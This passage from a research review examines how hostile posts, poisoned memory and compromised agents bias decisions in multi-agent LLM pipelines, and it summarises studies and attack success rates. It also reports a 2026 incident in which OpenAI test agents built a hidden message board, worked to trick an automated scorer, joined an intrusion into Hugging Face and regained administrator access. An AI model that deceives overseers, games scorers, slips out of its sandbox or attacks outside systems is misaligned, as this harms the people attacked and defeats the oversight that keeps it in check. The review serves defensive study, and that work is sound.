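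The company could protect itself by using the median, the middle of the five scores. The compromised agent's own score could not then change the result, because the medians would stay at the honest agents' 80 and 74. A post that added two points to Bidder B would also fail. For Bidder B to win, a post would have to close the six-point gap in the honest agents' scores. That may be possible, since the note with a low earlier score that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested cut some models' ratings by the equivalent of more than six points. If a similar post affected only Bidder A, Bidder B would have the higher median, and no score would look out of line with the rest.

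### Five analysts and one feed

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when every reviewer reads the same misleading material. They took 1,090 rumours from six news events and used GPT-4.1 mini to build a social media feed around each one. The feeds used factual material, selected and ordered to suggest the rumour without ever presenting it as established. For example, posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned people visible through the windows and a count of 13, which suggested 13 hostages although no post established that.

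Five analyst agents each read the feed and wrote a report with a conclusion, reasons and a confidence figure. They then learned the rumour for the first time and said whether the feed supported it. The analysts never saw one another's reports, a separation that is supposed to make a vote reliable. Hu and colleagues then passed the results to one of two deciders.

| Decider | What it used | Unsupported rumours accepted, by group of models |
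|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The five analysts' verdicts | 59.6–75.0% |
| Judge model | The original feed and the five reports | 57.7–69.5% |

Single analysts had accepted the rumours in an average of 74.4 per cent of runs with proprietary models and 70.3 per cent with open-weight models, so neither decider removed most of the error. In the Sydney case, three of the five analysts accepted the figure of 13 hostages, and the judge agreed. The judge sometimes corrected the group. Four of five analysts concluded that the suspect in an Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, but the judge rejected that conclusion.

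The judge's poor record is the more worrying result for the supplier example, because the judge could check the reports against the source. But the judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model that was also one of the 14 tested as analysts, and a stronger one might do better. Hu and colleagues didn't compare it with a judge that read only the feed, so we can't tell whether the reports swayed it or it made the same faulty inference by itself. Accepting a rumour was never justified, but it wasn't always a mistake, because some of the rumours were unverified rather than false.

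Removing the misleading material may not reverse the verdict either. In a separate test with six open-weight models, Hu and colleagues deleted the post that most strongly favoured the rumour when read alone. This overturned the verdict in 15.5 per cent of feeds, compared with 4.8 per cent when they deleted another post at random. Because the remaining posts usually sustained the verdict, an attacker could protect a bias by spreading it over several mild posts. A cleaner that removed only the worst one would often fail to reverse the verdict.

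*Lying with Truths* (2026), which used the same two ways of deciding, compares the vote to crowd-sourced fact-checking and the judge to an editorial board. Fact-checkers and editors can normally look for more evidence, but the agents could not.

A compromised agent can also aim its report directly at the decider. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 28 per cent success rate, in a test of a six-agent system, for attacks in which a compromised agent's output corrupted how the coordinating agent combined results. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) refined malicious reports by testing them on a copy of the coordinating agent. They reached success rates of up to 100 per cent against existing ways of combining answers.

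Wang and colleagues propose a decider that converts each report into a vector and selects the report most similar to a large enough group of the others. It withstood all the attacks they tried. But the method relies on honest reports forming the largest cluster, and in their tests malicious agents could change only their own answers. If a post biased most of the readers, their reports would resemble one another, and the decider would probably select one of them.

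### One agent with a binding decision

In some pipelines, one agent makes the decision and the others have to convince it. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, paired an agent seeking approval with an overseer whose decision was binding. The overseer checked a proposal against data-protection rules, a piece of code against a security policy, or a draft report against the registered research plan. Every request contained a reason to reject it. The overseers ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B or GPT-5.4 mini.

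Smith and colleagues instructed the proposing agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the overseer, and compared the approval rate with the rate in runs without that instruction.

| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise when the agent tried the tactic and followed its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points |

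Part of each rise comes from the experiment's design. An ordinary run ended at the overseer's first decision, but an agent with one of these instructions could keep arguing after a rejection, which gave the overseer more chances to approve. The categories also overlapped, since agents told to persuade without lying still made a false claim in 57 per cent of their runs.

The overseers handled open pressure much better than false claims. When they rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and said it had no bearing on the decision 77 per cent of the time. Check Point's agent had also become more careful when teammates argued openly for breaking a rule. In code review, however, many approvals rested partly on the proposing agent's claims about how the company ran its servers, which that agent had no way of knowing. The overseer then repeated these claims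 as fact, so anyone who read only its decision would see unsupported claims stated with the overseer's authority.

Another of the study's settings is closer to a notice board. Two research agents worked as equals and shared a forum, leaderboard and file store, but one had a hidden instruction to redirect the other's research. With that instruction, the share of runs in which the other agent substantially changed direction rose by 21.4 percentage points, and by more than 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model rated these changes. They concern one agent's line of work, and all the study's experiments involved only two agents, so the result doesn't show what a group of reviewers would decide.

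### When discussion corrects the error

A group that discusses its answers can recover from some shared mistakes. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to none, some or all of three honest agents, which then debated questions on common sense, morality and general knowledge. The agents ran on Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7 Flash or GPT-OSS 120B. To isolate the effect of discussion, the researchers compared each debate with a vote among three copies of the same model that answered separately, with the same number having read the passage.

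When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent could persuade agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or three were misinformed, debate improved accuracy by up to 24 points if the agents voted at the end, and by up to 29 if the last speaker's answer counted as the consensus. GLM and GPT-OSS made such gains on all three kinds of question. Llama's gains were less consistent, and on common-sense questions its debates did worse than the silent vote.

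A post that every agent reads is like the case where all three agents are misinformed, so letting readers discuss their reports could undo some of the damage. But debates in which every agent had read the false passage still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. The agents in these debates could also draw on what they already knew about the questions. Agents would not already know a company's private scoring policy, so discussing it might not help.

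When an honest agent disagreed with another agent, it adopted the other's answer no more often if that agent was misinformed than if it was honest. The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. Its answer prevailed in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first.

The number of agents on each side also clearly mattered in groups of five. Only 10 to 36 per cent of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Honest majorities won mostly by outvoting the misinformed agents, not by persuading them, and they lose that advantage if a misleading post reaches every agent.

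Becker and colleagues also tried adding a one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. This raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage and decided by vote, and did not measurably lower it when the passage was true. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy, probably because the other agents had already stated their answers. The debates used only passages that two models had confirmed as misleading, so both the damage and the possible gains are larger than they would be with an average false passage.

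### Favor Bias Strength

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far biased agents shift a system's final decisions towards a favoured group. The systems predicted whether school students would pass a course. Some agents had a covert instruction to favour female or male students in borderline cases.

The measure, Favor Bias Strength (FBS), compares predicted failure rates with and without the instruction:

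FBS = (*b*<sub>f</sub> − *r*<sub>f</sub>) + (*r*<sub>d</sub> − *b*<sub>d</sub>)

*b* is a group's predicted failure rate in the clean system and *r* is its rate in the biased one, while *f* marks the favoured group and *d* the disfavoured one. Suppose the clean system predicts that 30 per cent of each group will fail, and the biased one predicts failure for 20 per cent of the women and 35 per cent of the men. FBS is then 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. An FBS of zero means that the instruction changed nothing, even if the groups had unequal failure rates to begin with. Like the shift in a reader's score, FBS is a before-and-after difference, but it applies to the final decisions.

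In one design, an explanation agent summarised patterns in the data for a prediction agent. Another design added a conventional statistical model and a judge agent. If the statistical model and the prediction agent agreed, the system used the statistical model's result. Otherwise, the judge decided. The table shows FBS on the mathematics data when the instruction favoured women.

| Model | Predictor biased, no statistical model | Predictor biased, with statistical model and judge | Explainer, predictor and judge all biased | Sum of the three when biased one at a time |
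|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.090 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.476 | 0.077 | 0.366 | 0.188 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.125 | 0.065 | 0.083 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.183 | 0.044 | 0.143 | 0.194 |

Adding the statistical model and the judge reduced the average effect of a biased predictor by 74 per cent. The statistical model had never read the instruction, so its errors were independent of the bias, which might not be true of an additional language model's errors. The protection weakened when all three language-model agents were biased, because they disagreed with the statistical model more often, which sent more cases to a biased judge.

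Wu and colleagues conclude that biased agents together produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Their figures clearly support this only for Gemini 3. The excess for GPT-5.4 is small enough to be due to chance, and for the other three models the combined effect is smaller than the sum.

The agents received their bias through their own prompts, but one condition resembles a notice board. When only the explanation agent was biased, the prediction agent could pick up the bias only from the explanation agent's summary. How much of that bias reached the decision evidently depended a good deal on the language model. In the design without a statistical model, FBS was 0.228 for Gemini 3 and 0.145 for Qwen3.6+, but close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2.

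### From a planted rule to a decision

No known experiment follows a rule posted on a notice board through several readers' reports to a final decision. Zhang and Check Point both used boards but recorded what individual agents did. Hu and colleagues followed shared material to a decision, but their feeds contained no rules.

*SMSR* (2026) tests how a false rule affects a vote, though the rule was planted in an agent's memory and the voters were repeated runs of one system. The rule gave a wrong policy limit of $50,000. In a small test, the false limit won 93.3 per cent of the time when the software counted only matching wording as agreement. Poisoned runs all repeated the same figure, while clean runs split their vote by saying "I don't know" in many different ways. When the software grouped the answers by meaning, the false limit won 13.3 per cent of the time. A system that decides by counting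 free-text recommendations could make the same mistake, and a posted rule would give the biased readers matching words.

The closest match is the shared-memory attack by Ahn and Chang, in which three agents read a planted correction and then decided by strict majority. With the basic memory, the attack cut the team's accuracy from 83 to 16 per cent on TruthfulQA and from 67 to 12 per cent on the medical questions.

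The voting rule contributed to these results. When the insider took part in the final question, it had to win over only one of the two honest agents, whereas when an honest agent replaced it, the stored note had to mislead two of three. This may explain part of the difference between the two conditions, which Ahn and Chang attribute to the insider drawing attention to the note.

In further runs with the open model Gemma 4 31B, Ahn and Chang measured the probability that honest agents gave to the attacker's answer. It averaged 0.61 in the first round, when the agents had read the stored records but had not yet heard from any colleague. In the second round, it rose to 0.86 if the insider pointed to the note, and was 0.59 if there was no insider. When the insider made the same claim without a stored note, the probability was 0.03. Text that all the voters had read therefore did most of the damage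 before the discussion began. But the system presented that text as a record of past success, and a plain post on a notice board might influence agents less.

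## Which pipeline designs spread the bias and which reduce it

Developers decide how many agents read a post, what else those agents can see and how long the post stays up. The company in the supplier example could therefore change its exposure to a hostile post without changing its models.

Yang and colleagues list eight features of a system that affect how far an attack spreads, including its communication layout, its mix of agents and the way it stores shared text. They warn that these features often change together. For example, replacing handoffs with a notice board changes who reads each message and how long the text lasts, and may change who sees the source documents. A difference between two complete systems can therefore rarely be traced to a single feature.

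### Writing, reading and erasing

If all five agents can post, an attacker who compromises any one of them can write to the board. If only a coordinator can post, a compromised reviewer has to get the coordinator to post its rule. But a compromised coordinator would still reach every reader, and its posts are the ones they have most reason to trust.

A pipeline can make agents read every message or let them choose which to open. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from agent to agent, uses both designs. Normally, the software adds each message to an agent's prompt at the start of that agent's turn. In a "Message Pull" variant, the agent learns only that a message has arrived and must call a tool to read it. Compulsory reading puts a hostile post into every agent's context window, while optional reading lets an agent skip it. However, an agent that needs the others' notes will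 probably open them all.

If agents can delete posts from the board, a cleaner can remove a hostile rule, but a compromised agent can also remove the objections to it. On an append-only board, where agents can only add posts, both the rule and the objections stay up.

Deleting a post also doesn't help agents that have already read it. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that restoring a database to an earlier state does not clear corrupted reasoning from a model's context window. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores among the places to check for remaining copies. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change.

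### The compromised agent's position

An attacker's influence also depends on who listens to the compromised agent. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to study how people's opinions change in groups. In each round, agent *i* updates its belief *b*<sub>*i*</sub> as follows:

*b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = γ*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − γ)α*b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + (1 − γ)(1 − α) Σ *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>*b*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*)

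Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's original belief and γ is its stubbornness, the weight it keeps on that belief. The parameter α divides the remaining weight between the agent's latest belief and its colleagues' beliefs, and *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the share of attention it gives to colleague *j*. Each agent can have its own γ and α.

Suppose one of the company's five agents is compromised and always insists that Bidder B should win. The other four start certain that Bidder A should win. In each round, each honest agent gives 20 per cent weight to its original belief, 40 per cent to its latest belief and 40 per cent to its colleagues' beliefs, divided equally among those it hears from. From these invented numbers, the model calculates how strongly the honest agents eventually believe that Bidder B should win.

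| Layout | Position of the compromised agent | Honest agents' average belief in Bidder B |
|---|---|---|
| Star, where all messages pass through one agent | Centre | 67% |
| Every agent hears every other | Any | 33% |
| Star | Edge | 19% |

A board that every agent reads and writes to resembles the second row, and a board that only a coordinator writes to resembles a star. If the honest agents had no stubbornness, they would eventually reach 100 per cent in all three cases. With ten agents instead of five, the figure in the second row would fall to 18 per cent, because each honest agent would give the attacker a smaller share of the weight. That drop may not occur on a notice board, because a post that looks like a rule could keep its full weight however many other notes surround it.

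Abedini and colleagues found that the model closely matched discussions among agents from several model families, in both star and fully connected layouts. Their attacker was a persistent, persuasive agent that could not rewrite other agents' instructions, so the experiments did not test whether agents that read a post treat it as policy.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses the reproduction number from epidemiology to measure how unsupported claims spread between agents. A claim spreads if the number is above one and dies out if it is below one. Without a defence, the number was 0.86 when agents formed a ring and 1.21 in a scale-free network, where a few agents have most of the connections.

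### Ten agents scheduling meetings

Nakamura and colleagues measured an attack on actual notice boards in October 2025. In their main attack tests, ten agents running on GPT-4.1-mini had to schedule meetings. Each meeting's owner chose one of ten one-hour slots. The agents had private preferences and priorities, and for in-person meetings they also had to consider where the buildings were.

The agents first discussed their plans on append-only boards and then set the times. A graph determined which agents belonged to each board, so the system could have several boards with different members. Nakamura and colleagues scored the schedule by how well it served all the agents, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

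The tests used two attackers. One was a group member that could communicate its own preferences but could change messages only on its own board. The other was an outsider that could poison messages on any board.

| Attack | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 81.8 ± 9.0 |
| One adversarial agent | 81.7 ± 9.6 |
| One poisoned message | 80.8 ± 7.8 |
| Two poisoned messages | 80.6 ± 8.9 |
| Three poisoned messages | 79.1 ± 5.4 |

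The paper states that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the entire system, but also that the reduction in the score was "not significant" and the attacks had a fairly weak effect. These conclusions are hard to reconcile, and the figures support the second. The adversarial agent lowered the score by 0.1 points, and even the largest fall, 2.7 points, is small compared with the margins of error. The score fell further with each additional poisoned message, which may reflect a real trend, but the differences are too small to establish one.

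This doesn't show that notice boards are safe. The score covered every meeting, so an attacker could have moved one meeting to the slot it wanted without changing the total much. In the supplier example, the attacker cares about only one decision. A better test of bias would have recorded how often the attacker got its preferred slot.

Other attacks on the same system worked every time. One extracted private information that an agent had instructions not to reveal, and another overfilled the agents' context windows and caused an error in all 30 runs.

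### Stars, chains and meshes

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, compared layouts more directly by keeping the tasks and specialist roles the same. But they studied a different threat, in which a malicious user openly asked the system to do something harmful and no agent was compromised. They counted how often the system completed the request.

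In the star, an orchestrator divided the task among four specialists. In the chain, each specialist passed its output to the next. In the mesh, specialists communicated directly with one another, with no agent in charge. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Layout | Web browser (100 requests) | Writing code (160) | Desktop computer (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
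| Star | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star did worst in the browser, and the chain did worst at writing code. The chain also had the highest rate on the desktop, but it completed only seven requests there, compared with the star's four, so that ranking could easily be due to chance.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences to what each agent could see. In the browser, a specialist in the star might receive only an instruction to click a button, while agents in the mesh saw the whole request and could recognise it as harmful. In the coding chain, a design agent passed its work to a coder, a reviewer and a tester, so a harmful request could reach the coder looking like a normal specification. A hostile scoring rule could gain credibility in the same way if it reached the company's reviewers as part of another agent's finished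 work.

Another experiment gave every agent the full history of actions, observations and reasoning. This shared memory is close to a notice board that everyone reads. For code, it raised the rate of completed harmful requests from 17.5 to 23.8 per cent in the star design but lowered it from 20.6 to 15.0 per cent in the mesh. With 160 requests, either change could be due to chance. In the browser, shared memory changed the rate by only one or two percentage points.

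Shared memory did help with harmless work in one case, the browser mesh, where it raised the number of ordinary tasks completed from 34 to 41 out of 42. Developers therefore have a reason to share information widely, but a test of ordinary performance would not reveal any loss of security.

### Six existing systems with one malicious agent

An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, tested a threat closer to a hostile post. They attacked six existing multi-agent systems in 1,356 test cases, assuming one malicious agent each time. The attacks entered through an agent's inputs, its role description or messages that the attacker altered in transit, and were meant to hijack the task, disrupt it or extract confidential information. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B.

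Of these aims, disruption is the closest to biasing a judgement, because it includes misleading the other agents so that they fail at their task. The table gives the success rates for disruption with GPT-4o-mini. Only code tasks were available for MetaGPT.

| System | Layout | Mathematics | Code | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | One-way | – | 88.9% | – | – |
| Self Consistency | One-way | 74.5% | 76.9% | 16.3% | 16.5% |
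| AutoGen | Two-way | 52.7% | 90.9% | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| CAMEL | Two-way | 37.4% | 59.1% | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 54.7% | 45.8% | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| LLM Debate | Hierarchical | 64.8% | 86.7% | 22.1% | 22.5% |

The most vulnerable layout varied by subject. Self Consistency, in which five agents answer separately and a sixth combines their answers, was the easiest system to disrupt in mathematics and the hardest in medicine. AutoGen, which has two agents, did worst in the other three subjects. An and colleagues attribute the highest risks to simple one-way systems such as MetaGPT and Self Consistency. The hijacking results for code fit this, since attacks succeeded in 100 per cent of cases against MetaGPT and 95 per cent against Self Consistency, but they also succeeded in 100 per cent of cases against LLM Debate.

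CAMEL's low figures partly reflect its poor performance. Without an attack, it solved only 14 per cent of the code tasks, while each of the other systems solved more than half. As An and colleagues point out, a system may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions simply because it isn't capable enough.

Systems with the same layout can also differ widely in how well they resist attack. When the researchers kept the layout fixed and changed only the agents' role descriptions, an attack that spreads from agent to agent and blocks their work went from almost always succeeding to mostly failing.

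An and colleagues suggest that a critic, an agent whose job is to find faults, makes a system more robust. CAMEL and AgentVerse both have one. To see how well each system contained an attack, they calculated a Propagation Vulnerability Index (PVI):

PVI = Σ (*L*<sub>*a*</sub> / Σ *L*) × ASR<sub>*a*</sub>

ASR<sub>*a*</sub> is the attack's success rate when agent *a* is malicious, and *L*<sub>*a*</sub> is the number of steps from that agent to the final answer. If attacks succeed 20, 40 and 90 per cent of the time from agents three, two and one steps away, the PVI is (3 × 20 + 2 × 40 + 1 × 90) / 6, or about 38 per cent, compared with a simple average of 50. A high PVI means that attacks succeed even from agents far from the final answer.

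By this measure, CAMEL contained attacks better than AgentVerse. An and colleagues think this is because CAMEL's critic communicates in only one direction, while AgentVerse's exchanges many messages with other agents. But the two systems differ in other ways, and nobody changed the critic alone. However, compromising the critic did the most harm when the researchers tried to hijack CAMEL's mathematics tasks with GPT-4o. When they tried to disrupt mathematics tasks in Self Consistency and LLM Debate, compromising the agent that combined the answers did the most harm with all three models.

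### Why the rankings differ

The two studies rank layouts differently, partly because they put the hostile content in different places. A fully connected layout can help when the user's own request is harmful, because an agent that sees everything has a better chance of recognising the harm and refusing. The same layout can hurt when another agent is compromised, because it exposes every agent to the hostile messages.

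Hagag and colleagues built their own stars, chains and meshes around the same specialists. An and colleagues tested existing products from other research teams, which also differed in their number of agents (two to six), roles and number of rounds. Because An and colleagues compared whole systems, their results can't isolate the effect of the layout.

The two studies define "success rate" differently. In one it is the share of harmful requests that a system completed, and in the other it is the share of tasks in which an attacker achieved its aim. Yang and colleagues found similarly inconsistent definitions across the field and warn against ranking or combining such rates unless the definitions match.

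### What readers cannot check

A divided task can go wrong without any attacker, because agents may not pass on everything that a later agent needs. Li and Wang (2026) studied this in *Governance at the Boundary* using simulated bank cases, in which agents had to check customers' identities and decide whether to escalate a case. They compared a single agent with a three-stage pipeline and with a coordinator that assigned work to subagents. In the divided systems, each agent received only a written summary of the others' work.

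The researchers recorded how often the summaries omitted a relevant fact that one agent had found. The table covers cases where the fact had to pass through two handoffs.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Coordinator and subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 lost | 9 of 16 lost | 22 of 26 lost |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 lost | 1 of 30 lost | 1 of 18 lost |

Missing facts caused both missed escalations and unnecessary ones. In one type of case, the lost fact pointed to a hidden owner whom the bank should have screened, and the system failed to escalate. In another, a customer's name matched that of a politically exposed person, but the date of birth and nationality did not. When the summary left out these differences, the system escalated a harmless case.

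Li and Wang conclude that dividing a task makes agents comply less well with policy, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that facts are lost. A single agent has no handoffs, so it scores zero by definition. Across all three designs and both models, only 8 of 596 runs completed the task in full compliance with policy, too few to show which design complied best. The loss of facts was also severe only with the weaker model.

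Every agent in these runs had the bank's full policy, so the study shows what happens when agents lose facts about a case. Losing the policy itself would create a further problem for readers of a notice board. Suppose the company's policy awards up to 15 points for quality of support but forbids points for features that only one bidder offers. If a reader receives only a summary that mentions the 15 points, it can't tell from that summary that a post awarding ten of them for Bidder B's unique feature breaks the policy.

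A post can agree with part of a policy and still violate the policy as a whole. An agent that has only that part cannot detect the violation, however careful it is, but it can look up the full policy or refuse to apply the post's rule until someone confirms it. In a small additional test of single agents, Li and Wang found no systematic difference between agents that had the full policy in their context and agents that had to search for it.

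### Mixing models

If all five agents run on the same model, a post that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Using different models may not prevent this, because their errors overlap too, as Kohli's panel showed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also tended to make similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

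Groups that mix different models have given uneven results. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested combinations of models in code generation, in peer review and in hiring decisions where one evaluator was adversarial. None of the combinations produced the expected diversity. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), working with different models made gpt-20b 17 to 79 per cent less susceptible to influence, depending on the dataset, but made Llama-70b more susceptible. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), which studies debates with one compromised participant, cautions that mixed panels are neither always unsafe nor always beneficial. Models differ greatly in how much the same text influences them, so choosing less susceptible models may matter more than mixing different ones.

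### Which design conditions have support

More than one study supports each of these conditions, though none tested it with a scoring rule posted on a board:

- Hostile text affects more agents when more of them receive it directly. Lee and Tiwari found this when they compared global with local messaging, and *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* found that unsupported claims spread more in a better-connected network.
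- Agents resist better when they see the whole task or all the evidence. This is how Hagag and colleagues explain the mesh's result in the browser, and Xiao and Yu found that the order of documents stopped mattering for nearly all models once they had every document in full.
- Removing the source does not remove the influence. Ahn and Chang's stored notes worked after the insider had left, and agents in MemHarmBench followed a stored rule after the researchers had deleted the content it came from.
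- Mixing models does not reliably protect a group. Hsu and colleagues found no significant benefit in their chains of agents, which agrees with *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*.

Other conditions rest on a single study:

- Role descriptions can matter as much as layout, and a critic that communicates in one direction may limit the spread of an attack (An and colleagues).
- Adding honest agents reduces the influence of one persuasive attacker (Abedini and colleagues).
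- Summaries passed between agents can lose facts that a policy decision depends on, at least with a weaker model (Li and Wang).
- Shared memory can make harmful outcomes more or less common depending on the layout and the task, but the measured differences are small (Hagag and colleagues).

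## Shared boards in use by large groups of agents

Most of the experiments described so far involved ten agents or fewer. In 2026, groups of hundreds or thousands of agents also used shared boards, and several of those boards left detailed records. Studies of these records report no outside attacker planting posts, but they can still show how a rule or habit spreads through a large group, and how hard it is to tell whether agents copied it or each arrived at it independently.

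### The OpenAI message board

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. It meant most of these agents to stay isolated from one another, but they installed software through a shared package manager called Artifactory.

According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the first notes appeared there in May. On 12 May, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking any other agent to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could build this first board without exploiting a security flaw.

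On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to a test in which agents were using the package manager as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. Heavy use by the agents brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had built a new board by writing messages in folder names.

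Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of that training took place while the earlier board existed, so the agents may have learned to look for a board rather than discovering the second one afresh.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers the week from 7 to 13 July. METR, which evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used the new board. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

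The agents attacked another company, but nobody is known to have attacked the agents through their board. METR attributed about 95 per cent of the agents to the internal model and 5 per cent to GPT-5.6 Sol, though it could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

Accounts of the incident give very different numbers of messages because they count different things.

| Number | What it counts |
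|---|---|
| About 20 million | All files and folders in the part of the package manager that held the board |
| About 1.2 million | Entries starting with "zz", which the agents used to mark messages |
| Over 70,000 | Separate messages and files |

The agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. METR reassembled these and identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, with a few thousand more probably among the entries it could not classify. METR gives the total of 70,000 for the period up to 13 July, but the copy of the board it counted ran to 19 July, so some of the messages may have been posted after 13 July.

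### Assignments and a shared mistake

Many posts on this board assigned work to other agents. One agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents acted as recruiters, sometimes heavily pressuring agents to run experiments that could make them fail their own tasks.

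No human had put PHASEONE[big] in charge, but METR suggests that agents may have taken these requests as instructions. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief about the automated scorer. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted to trick the scorer into passing them. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they held back because they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways around this check, which OpenAI had never implemented.

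The agent that started the board passed this belief on to PHASEONE[big] as a fact, so the false rule may have spread through the board. But the agents' instructions also included the claim that other methods would fail, and agents had read a research paper that seemed to confirm it. They could have reached the same conclusion without the board. OpenAI ran no matching group without a board, so the posts' contribution is unknown.

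The agents' decision to join the intrusion is equally hard to interpret. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent soon took part, although at least one judged the activity malicious and stayed out. According to METR, agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their tasks, but wanted to help their peers and expected the results to be useful. Most of the agents also ran on the same model and had the same problem to solve. Check Point's experiment, inspired by this incident, varied the peers' behaviour while keeping the task fixed.

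METR's account of the agents' reasoning calls for some caution. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

Agents' messages on the board also remained after their runs ended. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package manager and used it to regain administrator access. The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that had carried messages.

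### Rules without an enforcer

The agents developed rules for managing shared resources, using the words HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". METR found that these rules helped the agents avoid interfering with one another, but coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) notes that some conventions spread by imitation, while agents reinvented others in parallel. It leaves open whether the agents enforced any of these conventions, because showing enforcement would require evidence of how often agents complied and what happened to those that did not.

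Two groups of agents used similar prefixes for different practical reasons. On the OpenAI board, the prefix "zz" moved messages to the top of a list sorted in reverse alphabetical order. On a public wiki, agents gave backup pages the prefix "ZZZ" because a moderator was deleting pages alphabetically and would reach those pages last. The similarity does not by itself show that one group copied the other.

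The sender's name on the OpenAI board was part of the message text, so the format did not stop an agent from writing under another agent's name. Signed posts are meant to prevent this.

### Copying on a public wiki

The wiki belonged to a group of small German sites that received about 15,000 edits between 24 May and 22 June 2026. The editors were agents from OpenAI's testing systems, and many helped one another with a timed test. Each agent answered a series of similar questions, so an agent on the fourth question could leave notes for others still on the second. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied the 1,201 usernames that had written on pages about the test.

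The site's records contain every edit, and researchers can also use them to reconstruct what agents could see at the time, which was the page itself and a list of recent changes. De Marzo and colleagues compared this with what each agent did next. Agents chose options roughly in proportion to how often those options appeared. For example, a page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 changes had about a one-in-five chance of being an agent's next choice.

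When agents chose a page, its visibility mattered much more than how many others had used it. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten lines in the list as one with a single line. Having fifty earlier writers rather than a few made almost no difference when pages were equally visible.

To separate copying from independent habits, De Marzo and colleagues looked at 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. They modelled the probability that an agent writes form A as

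P(A) = μ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>)ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among the examples already on the page. μ<sub>A</sub> is the chance that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and μ<sub>B</sub> is the reverse. Both describe what agents would do without copying. Their sum averaged 0.09 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capitalization.

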